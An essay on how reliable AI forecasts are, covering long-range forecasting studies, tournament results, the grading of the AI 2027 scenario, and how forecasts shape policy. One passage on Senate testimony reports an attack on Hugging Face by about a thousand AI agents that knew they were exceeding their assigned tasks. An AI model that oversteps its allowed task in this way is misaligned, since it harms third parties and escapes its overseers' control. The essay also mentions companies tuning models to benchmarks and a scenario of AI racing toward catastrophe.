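The dispute over restricting AI is partly about how much to trust forecasts. AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known offer some evidence, but most covered only a few years, and choosing a path for AI means judging what could happen over decades. Older forecasts on other subjects give some idea of how well people can predict that far ahead.

### Long-range forecasts on other subjects

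Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found surprisingly little to learn from old ones. Many are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might qualify if "wide access" means access for thousands of people, but not if it means billions.

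Precise forecasts can be hard to learn from too. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which was only a few per cent too high. But forecasters of that period rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline either, so nobody can tell whether they did better than someone who just extended the trend. Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies later checked the forecasts.

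Tetlock's work on political experts avoided most of these problems. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Participants counted as experts on the subjects they had specialised in. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last 25-year deadline passed in 2022.

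The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The last column gives the score for assigning every question the same probability, equal to how often change happened.

| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Experts | Non-experts | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 of 42 questions | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
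| Borders | 9 of 40 questions | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

When the nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. Expertise made little or no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did in the nuclear forecasts.

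So people can forecast some things 25 years ahead with some accuracy. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, in what turned out to be a placid period, which they describe as "loading the methodological dice". The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country. AI has changed much faster than the list of nuclear powers, so it would be a mistake to expect AI forecasts to be as accurate.

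In 1997, the study's nuclear experts put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other participants put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, though they would have scored worse if someone had. But both groups had thought that outcome the most likely, so it is very weak evidence of which group judged the risk correctly. Likewise, if no AI disaster happens by 2030, the people who gave the lowest probabilities will score best, even if the danger was considerable.

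Most of Tetlock's forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the forecast period got longer. A 10% risk over five years implies a risk of about 41% over 25 years if the danger stays constant, because 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. If one expert's estimate is for 2030 and another's is for 2100, both probably contain some of this error, which affects any comparison between them.

### The 2022 tournament

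The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about near-term events as well as extinction, and by 2025 its organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
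| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, the superforecasters especially. Better language models were behind all four results, so the four misses look more like one big mistake about how fast those models would improve.

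The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year were 32 to 60 times too high. A planner who had assumed that every technology would arrive sooner than the forecasters said would have been badly wrong about the climate technologies.

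Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical superforecaster or expert did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the present trend would continue. Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but still didn't clearly beat predicting that the trend would continue.

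The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose estimates of long-term risk to believe, but participants who forecast well in the short run were no more and no less worried about extinction than the rest. The superforecasters' poor result on AI progress is only weak evidence against their low estimate of the danger. In the institute's later study, worried participants and sceptics expected about the same capabilities by 2100 and still disagreed about the risk by a factor of more than 100. A question due in 2030 will separate superforecasters from experts more sharply, because superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists.

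### Forecasts from 2024 and 2025

People who made forecasts after the release of ChatGPT had much more to go on, but most still expected slower progress than occurred. In October 2026 Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared his own and others' forecasts with what had happened. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

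| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
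| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

The worst miss was the date by which AI would solve a famous mathematics problem. More than 1,000 AI researchers forecast it in a December 2024 survey, which gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. Less than two years later, AI agents at OpenAI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the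 few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but when thousands of people make predictions, a few bold ones will come true even if nobody has any special skill.

Todd attributes his errors to two causes. AI had improved faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial but is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores on a hard test can seem flat for a year just before AI masters it. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he thinks his forecasts have been better since.

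Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) confirmed the new trend, finding strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Epoch attributes the acceleration to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Simple extrapolation would still have done well on at least one important measure, since METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown through 2025 at a rate consistent with the historical trend.

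Forecasters also overestimated some progress. In a survey about AI in 2025, they expected the best system to score 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but it scored 81%. AI company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

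Expert opinion also shifted a good deal over this period, so an official who consulted experts in October 2025 would have heard quite different views from one who asked in December. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how many experts pushed their AGI dates back during 2025, then brought them forward again within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and praised them as "alien tools" two months later.

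### Whether the tests can be trusted

A forecast of a test score is easy to check, but the score matters only if it reflects something people care about. Sarma and colleagues think public benchmarks are failing as measures of progress. When the MMLU benchmark appeared in 2020, the best model scored about 43% and human experts around 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86%, and soon so many models scored in the high 80s that the test was little use for comparing them. Some models may also have been trained on the questions. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 reconstructed it 57% of the time.

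Companies can also influence the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, without the contributing mathematicians knowing. The model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version people could download. Some of the "underestimates" in Todd's table could therefore reflect better test preparation more than better AI.

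The mathematical results of 2026 are the best answer to this worry. Nobody can train a model on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, and a proof is either right or wrong. Whatever one thinks of FrontierMath, these results show that forecasters underestimated AI's ability in mathematics, though not that they underestimated it in work where success is harder to check.

Self-reports are an even weaker source. Sarma and colleagues cite an early 2025 experiment in which METR gave experienced software developers AI tools for some tasks but not others. The developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. AI has improved enormously since then, so the result is little guide to how useful it is now. But it's a reason for caution about forecasts that start from employees' estimates of their own productivity, as some of the AI Futures Project's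 do.

One person or team usually builds each of the models behind many timeline forecasts, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Cotra's model drew thoughtful criticism, but researchers haven't built a set of competing models as climate scientists have. In an analysis of 95 older predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as the least reliable signals, and trends in computing power and investment as the most reliable.

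### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains so many dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the actual pace of progress on each quantity relative to the predicted pace. They concluded in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July after a preliminary look at newer data.

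The individual predictions behind the total varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The authors had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. They judged most of their descriptions to be on track, including one of AI assistants that can order a meal or sum up a spreadsheet but struggle to attract regular users.

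Several of the grades required judgement. Time horizons were slightly ahead of the forecast from the authors' model, but a third behind a graph they had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure from 65% to 75%. The authors graded their own predictions, although 65% is not a flattering score and they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet.

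Planners can use the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume that the scenario is wrong only about speed. The grading can't establish that, because none of the most important events had happened yet.

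### The revision of November 2026

In November the AI Futures Project found that it had underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research, which may be the most important quantity in its model. The evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

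Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the increase, which gives roughly the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although it had been well behind on most of the quantities graded earlier in the year.

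Kokotajlo and his coauthors changed their forecasts accordingly. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their methods still gave dates more than a year apart. For AI able to replace the researchers, the August model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Extending the trend in employees' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

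The old model gave a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more. Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if that were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the old model would then raise their probability from 4% to 20%, because 0.04 × 0.6 is a fifth of 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1, and would still think METR had probably overestimated. The authors raised theirs much further, which makes sense only if they had stopped trusting the old model. They looked for what had gone wrong with it but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

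METR's estimate has weaknesses. METR got a lower figure when it included other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. The 80% share is a guess. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers, but they also prevent outsiders from telling whether the August model or METR's measurement failed.

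The revision still suggests that the ranges in such models can be too narrow. Three experienced forecasters with a detailed model and recent data had almost ruled out a result that they accepted less than three months later.

### Capabilities, social effects and policies

Nearly all the AI forecasts scored so far are about what AI can do. Choosing a safer path also requires forecasts of how AI will affect society and how a particular policy would change the risk. Forecasters who are good at one of these three kinds of forecast are not necessarily good at the others.

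| What people forecast | Example | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A score on FrontierMath | Dozens of results, mostly underestimates |
| Social effects | Growth in GDP, jobs lost | A few results, with revenue too low and economic effects about right |
| Effects of a policy on risk | How much a treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe | Almost nothing scored |

The forecasts for GDP and employment have been accurate so far. Most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and Todd had written that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. They deserve only modest credit, because the economy usually carries on as normal. Their forecast matches the no-change rule that individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat, and its accuracy doesn't show that the same people would foresee a sudden change.

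People can agree about AI capabilities and still disagree sharply about their effects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to assume that AI had outperformed people on month-long research projects, both groups gave roughly 20%. But the specialists gave at least an 18% chance to each of several extreme social effects, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap.

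None of those answers can be checked yet. METR's figure for Anthropic doesn't settle the question about speed, because it covers only one company and uses a different measure and starting period. Even if the threefold acceleration happened tomorrow, an official wouldn't learn from it which group was right about its consequences.

Forecasts of how a policy would change risk matter most for choosing a path, but almost nobody has scored them because we can only observe what happens with the policy or without it, not both. If countries sign a treaty and avoid disaster, nobody can see what would have happened without it. In the earlier example, an agreement to slow AI down carried an average risk of 8.8%, against 11.8% for fixing problems step by step. A researcher would need to observe about 1,600 worlds following each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference from the outcomes.

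Smaller conditional forecasts are hard to test because governments rarely adopt the policies they depend on. Participants in the Metaculus workshop gave the restriction they expected to be most effective against AI self-improvement only a 7% chance of being adopted, so their estimate of its effect will probably never be tested.

Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore's prediction that computer chips would steadily improve became a target that the industry planned around, and he called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A warning can instead prevent the outcome it predicts. If a forecaster says that a model will probably help someone build a weapon, and the developer withholds the model because of that warning, the forecast looks wrong even though it was useful.

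Forecasters could still build a track record on some policy questions. Before a reporting law takes effect, they could predict how many more incidents companies will disclose, or how much longer companies will test a model before release. Where several states adopt similar laws in different years, researchers could check the predicted effect by comparing the states that adopted the law with those that waited. A good record on such questions would be some reason to trust the same forecasters about a treaty, though Tetlock's results on borders and nuclear weapons show that skill can carry over poorly between subjects that look closely related.

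### What errors cost a planner

Underestimating AI progress mainly reduces the time available to prepare. Suppose a government needs two years to build a system for testing dangerous models, and forecasters say it will need the system in three. It can wait a year before starting and still finish on time. But if progress is twice as fast as forecast, dangerous models arrive after 18 months and the system is finished 18 months late. If progress is half as fast, the system is ready three years early, and the government pays to maintain it before needing it.

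For a testing system, preparing too much is clearly less harmful than preparing too little, so Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They add that everyone can see after a disaster that the government failed to prepare, but officials can easily give too little weight to the harm from preparing too much because it is spread across many people and years.

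Precautions taken because of a forecast that proves too fast do more harm when they restrict AI development. A slowdown would delay new medicines and could use up the political support that a later one would need. Forecasts that are too fast can also make people abandon slow projects. Someone convinced in April 2025 that superintelligence would arrive in 2027 might have seen no point in starting work on a treaty that takes five years. That decision still looks reasonable under the AI Futures Project's latest dates, but under most other forecasts it would have been a serious mistake.

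The example of the two strategies shows how to weigh the errors against each other. If takeoff is rapid, a government that wrongly chose to fix problems step by step faces a 25% risk instead of 10%, an increase of 15 percentage points. If takeoff is gradual, a government that wrongly chose to slow AI down faces an 8% risk instead of 3%, an increase of 5 points. Slowing down is the better choice when the chance of a rapid takeoff is above 5 ÷ (5 + 15), which is the 25% threshold given earlier. If both mistakes raised the risk by the same amount, the threshold would be 50%.

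It seems safer for planners to treat the published ranges of AI forecasts as too narrow, especially on the early side, than to move every forecast a few years earlier. Moving them earlier would have worked well in 2022 and 2025, but many forecasters have already responded to their past results by shortening their timelines, so the same correction could now overshoot. It also seems safer to check each forecast against a simple continuation of the trend. If a panel expects much slower progress than that, its members should be able to explain what will slow it down.

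## Whether forecasts change decisions, and whether the changes make AI safer

An accurate forecast lowers the risk from AI only if four things happen in turn:

1. The forecast reaches someone with the power to act.
2. It changes what that person believes.
3. The new belief changes a choice.
4. The new choice is safer than the old one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast has a 50% chance of reaching the right official, a 40% chance of then changing the official's mind, and a 20% chance of then changing a decision. It would change a decision 4% of the time. If 70% of changed decisions lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and the rest raise it by 2, a changed decision lowers the risk by 1.5 points on average, so the forecast lowers it by an average of 0.06 points. If more than 60% of changed decisions raised the risk, the forecast would raise it on average, and a more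 persuasive forecast would raise it further.

### How far the known cases go

There is plenty of public evidence that forecasts have reached powerful people. There is much less evidence that the forecasts have changed decisions, and almost none that those changes have made AI safer.

| Case | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Official reports cite forecasting studies | The forecasts reached people who advise governments |
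| The US vice president read *AI 2027* | He knew of the scenario, but no decision is known to have followed |
| A member of the House of Lords asked about *AI 2027* | The minister didn't discuss the scenario in his answer |
| A US law orders the Pentagon to study AI's likely course | Congress chose to use forecasts, but named none |
| A funder asked for better AI tests, citing the 2022 tournament | The tournament contributed to a choice |
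| Forecasters advised AI companies and US security officials | The forecasters report an influence on decisions, but the details are secret |

Citations are the easiest evidence to find that forecasts influence decisions, but they don't show that a forecast changed anything, because people who write official reports often cite a number to support something they would have recommended anyway. The International AI Safety Report, several RAND reports and Stanford University's yearly AI Index all cite the Forecasting Research Institute, which has also briefed the US Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science ministry.

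*AI 2027* reached more senior readers than most forecasts. Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President JD Vance among its millions of readers. In May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Soon afterwards he interviewed Vance, who said he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance didn't know, and worried that China would carry on. Some critics concluded that the scenario had failed, because Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were impressed that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Nobody knows what he would have said if he hadn't read it, and the US government had treated new technology as a contest with China for years.

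In January 2026, a member of Britain's House of Lords asked how the government was preparing for the risks described in analyses such as *AI 2027*. The minister, Lord Leong, described the research of the government's AI Security Institute and its work with other countries, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another member asked for a timetable for the law on superintelligence that the government had promised to consult on, and Leong gave no date. Less than two weeks later, he included a forecast in his answer, telling the Lords that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). He again pointed to the institute, and the government's policy had not changed.

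American legislators have shown more alarm. At a June 2025 congressional hearing on competition with China, one witness described a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI may arrive before anyone is ready, and another called AI's development difficult, if not impossible, to predict (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a congressman who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. That same week, Congress was close to barring states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate dropped the plan days later, but senators had objected to it largely over states' rights and child safety.

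U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, comes closest of any law to requiring foresight. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee of its most senior officials by April 2026. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, meet at least every three months, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Since the law doesn't cite a forecast or scenario, nobody can credit it to a particular one.

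The committee has to plan both for adopting advanced AI and for reducing the risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for LawAI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, presents the committee as important for competing with China. Officials who became convinced that AGI was near could recommend tighter controls, a faster military build-up, or both.

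AI companies' safety frameworks mostly tie their safeguards to what a model can do in tests, so they have little need to cite forecasts. But companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and they can draw on outside forecasts and surveys. This gives forecasters a way to influence company planning, though a company can make the estimate without changing its plans.

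The best public example of a forecast contributing to a decision is Coefficient Giving's call for proposals for better AI benchmarks, which cited the 2022 tournament. The institute says it heard that the tournament had played a part in the decision. Participants had expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their answers showed that scores on these tests had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. AI mastered the tests much sooner than participants forecast, which made new ones more urgent. It is harder to say whether the new benchmarks made anyone safer, because they can expose a dangerous ability but also give companies something to train towards.

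The institute also says it has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a more capable model needs, and has advised senior US national security officials. It can't publish most of the details. This is plausible, since companies and security agencies rarely discuss the advice they get, but it means the only evidence comes from an organisation that benefits from seeming influential. A company could help by publishing what it would have done without the forecast.

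### Why decision-makers ignore forecasts

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because few forecasts show how a decision would affect the outcome. A health minister told that there is a 20% chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals within two years also needs to know how much a policy would change that chance, for example that it would fall to 12% if hospitals had to fix known flaws within 30 days. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive also finds these conditional forecasts the most helpful to decision-makers, but admits that it is still hard to fit them to what officials need.

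Better questions won't help unless someone has to look at the answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that officials rarely build forecasts into their plans unless senior people organise it. The Pentagon committee at least schedules time for senior officials to consider the subject every three months.

Someone also has to turn the forecast into a political plan. In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht argues that almost nobody does this for AI. He describes a pipeline from forecasts to political strategy to lobbying, with too little work on strategy. Some people told him that the strategy work exists but is secret. He doubts this because AI safety advocates have willingly published other sensitive plans, and because their campaigns would have gone better if they had used their own forecasts.

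His examples come from 2023 and 2024. Campaigners didn't foresee that AI's growing economic value would turn governments against safety summits, and France steered its summit away from the subject. They became too closely tied to one American party, and the next president repealed Biden's order on AI. California's governor vetoed a safety bill that determined which models to cover partly by computing power, which was becoming a less precise measure. These are mostly failures to predict politics. A perfect forecast of AI capabilities wouldn't have prevented the first two, so campaigners may need political forecasters as much as better AI timelines.

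Leicht thinks AI laws pass mainly in short *policy windows*, such as the weeks after a serious case of misuse or the first visible job losses. An organisation needs allies and a reputation on the issue before the window opens. A group that expects job losses to come first should work with trade unions now, though the unions would be less useful if the first crisis were a biological attack. He therefore wants each organisation to commit to one trajectory, even though it could become nearly obsolete if it chose the wrong one.

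A made-up example shows when betting on one window is worthwhile. Suppose one of five equally likely windows will open. An organisation that has prepared for that window has a 60% chance of getting its law passed, while an organisation that has prepared a little for all five has a 10% chance. A blind bet succeeds 12% of the time (0.2 × 60%), hardly better than hedging. If a forecast can identify a window with a 40% chance of opening, betting on that window succeeds 24% of the time. If five organisations each bet on a different window, one of them is always ready, and the movement has a 60% chance. So Leicht's advice works best if organisations agree to bet on different windows, which depends less on anyone having a good forecast.

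Organisations can also ignore forecasts they paid for. The founder of a company that has run forecasting programmes for more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks says that clients left because too few employees took part or because managers didn't use the results, never because the predictions were inaccurate. Managers liked forecasts that supported their plans, but acting on the others meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. Getting a meeting with the right US officials often takes an introduction from a former senior official, and a contract can take months more.

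That experience suggests getting managers to agree in advance how a forecast would change a decision, as they would with a trigger. It comes from one businessman who sells forecasting and has a reason to blame his customers, but it fits what happened in the House of Lords. The minister didn't dispute the forecasts, but he wasn't committed to acting on them.

People can also react to the same warning in opposite ways. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders pointed to Coxon's statement and said "that is why" he would soon propose a ban on superintelligence. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon's warning gave no probability or date. Sanders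 was already worried about AI, and the resignation seems to have given both men a new argument for what they already believed.

### Forecasts that speed up a race

Someone who believes that enormously powerful AI is close may decide to build it first. A guest on *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, accuses *AI 2027* of helping to bring about the race it describes. He says the same of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Leicht says the suspicion that such forecasts are self-fulfilling is well justified.

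Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. The scenario could still worsen the race, depending on which parts readers believe. It gives an early date for transformative AI and describes racing that kills everyone. Readers who believe both have a reason to slow down, but those who believe the date and dismiss the danger as fiction have a reason to hurry. The risk is therefore that readers find the date more convincing than the warning.

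Forecasts can also attract investment, but this probably has little effect on when transformative AI arrives. In the simplified version of Cotra's model, effective computation doubles 1.3 times a year. If an essay persuaded companies to spend 10% more on training, that would add about 0.14 doublings and bring transformative AI forward by less than six weeks. Few essays could have that much influence on companies whose own leaders were already predicting AGI. When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that AGI would arrive within five years. A forecast that brought a government into the race could matter far more, because a government can relax rules, provide money and rule out cooperation with rivals.

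A shared forecast can also help people prepare. Moore's Law gave chip companies, investors and governments a common schedule, and Sarma and colleagues think shared AI timelines could coordinate safety research and regulation in the same way. But companies may use the dates as production targets while nobody uses them as deadlines for safety work.

Forecasters can reduce this risk by presenting the date, the danger and a remedy together. Kokotajlo (2026) did so before a US Senate subcommittee in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028. He then described a recent attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by about a thousand AI agents that knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks. Finally, he asked for much more openness from AI companies and a large cut in the computing power they use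 for AI research. A senator could still remember only the date, though most of the five-minute speech was about other things.

### Heeded warnings and missed dates

If people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look foolish. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. They had some reason to, since some countries that did much less also had few problems. Nobody could tell from the quiet New Year how much of the work had been necessary. Earlier tests were better evidence, because engineers had set test systems to the year 2000 and seen some of them fail.

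Kokotajlo could face the same problem. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half of their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting that share, for example to 10%. If a company's computing power doubles every year, this fivefold cut would return its computing power for research to the level of about 2.3 years earlier. If the Senate followed his advice, companies would be much less likely to automate AI research by the end of 2028, and critics could then call his forecast wrong. He told the senators to expect the trend lines of progress towards automation to bend downwards if the slowdown is real.

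Forecasters can make a warning possible to check even if people heed it, by also predicting things that will be seen before anyone acts. For example, if they expect a new model to be able to plan an attack, they can predict which tests it will pass. Even if the developer then withholds the model, the test results will show whether the forecasters were right about its abilities.

If a forecast date passes without the event, and nobody did anything to prevent it, the forecaster made a mistake and should lose some credibility. But people often blame forecasters for mistakes they didn't make. Even Sarma and colleagues at RAND say Kokotajlo moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, although his median when *AI 2027* came out was 2028. If careful researchers remember the title better than the forecast, busy politicians probably will too. A range of years in the title would have been duller,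 but it would have made the forecast harder to misremember.

Exaggeration can do similar damage. Leicht says that campaigners overstated how much harm AI would soon do, partly because they didn't expect companies to develop decent protections against misuse, and that overstating the harm made them less credible. If an organisation exaggerates one danger, officials may stop listening to its warnings about others.

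Sarma and colleagues call revisions to forecast dates a sign of health, and think the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little practical importance when medians of 2050 or later were common five years earlier. They are right about the overall direction, but three years is enough time to build a testing agency. It would also have been unwise to dismiss the forecasters when their dates moved later. By November 2026 the dates had moved earlier again, and Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

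### Low estimates that weaken safeguards

Reassuring forecasts can also do harm, although people worry about them less. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a safeguard that would halve the chance of an attack causing $20 billion of damage. If the chance is 3%, the safeguard prevents $300 million of expected damage and is worth buying. If forecasters put the chance at 0.4%, it appears to prevent only $40 million, and a company that trusts them won't buy it. If the true chance is 3%, the forecast has left people less safe than having no forecast would have.

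Some critics suspect that something like this has already happened. They find the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament absurd, and think advice based on such views may have weakened AI companies' scaling policies. Others suspect the companies would have adopted the same policies anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute replies that its work in this area has mostly been about biological and cyber attacks, where superforecasters and specialists agree much more closely. That is a good answer to the criticism about extinction estimates, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the advice.

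A low estimate can also be correct, and then the company can spend the money on more serious dangers. The safeguard in the example is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 1%, so the company should ask how confident the forecasters are that the chance is lower. An answer of "0.4%, but it could easily be 2%" would be a good reason to investigate further before deciding against the safeguard.

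### Forecasters with a stake in the result

Forecasts of powerful AI can benefit AI companies by attracting investors, and they may also lead to rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. This is why Sacks's suspicion appeals to people, whether or not he was right about Coxon. Independent forecasters can have a financial interest too. Aschenbrenner started an AI-focused investment fund after publishing *Situational Awareness*. He may have been betting on a forecast he sincerely believed, but he now benefits if other investors come to believe it.

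Forecasters can also have less direct interests in what they predict. Some forecasting groups work with the companies they study and could lose access if their findings are harsh. Others depend on donors who worry about AI, and may find it easier to raise money when the danger looks close. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he had left OpenAI partly to speak more freely. That removed one pressure, but he now runs a nonprofit whose reputation depends on AI advancing quickly.

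Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If five forecasters make unrelated errors, averaging their forecasts cuts the typical error by about 55%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts it by only about 8%, so five forecasters from the same social circle may provide little more information than one.

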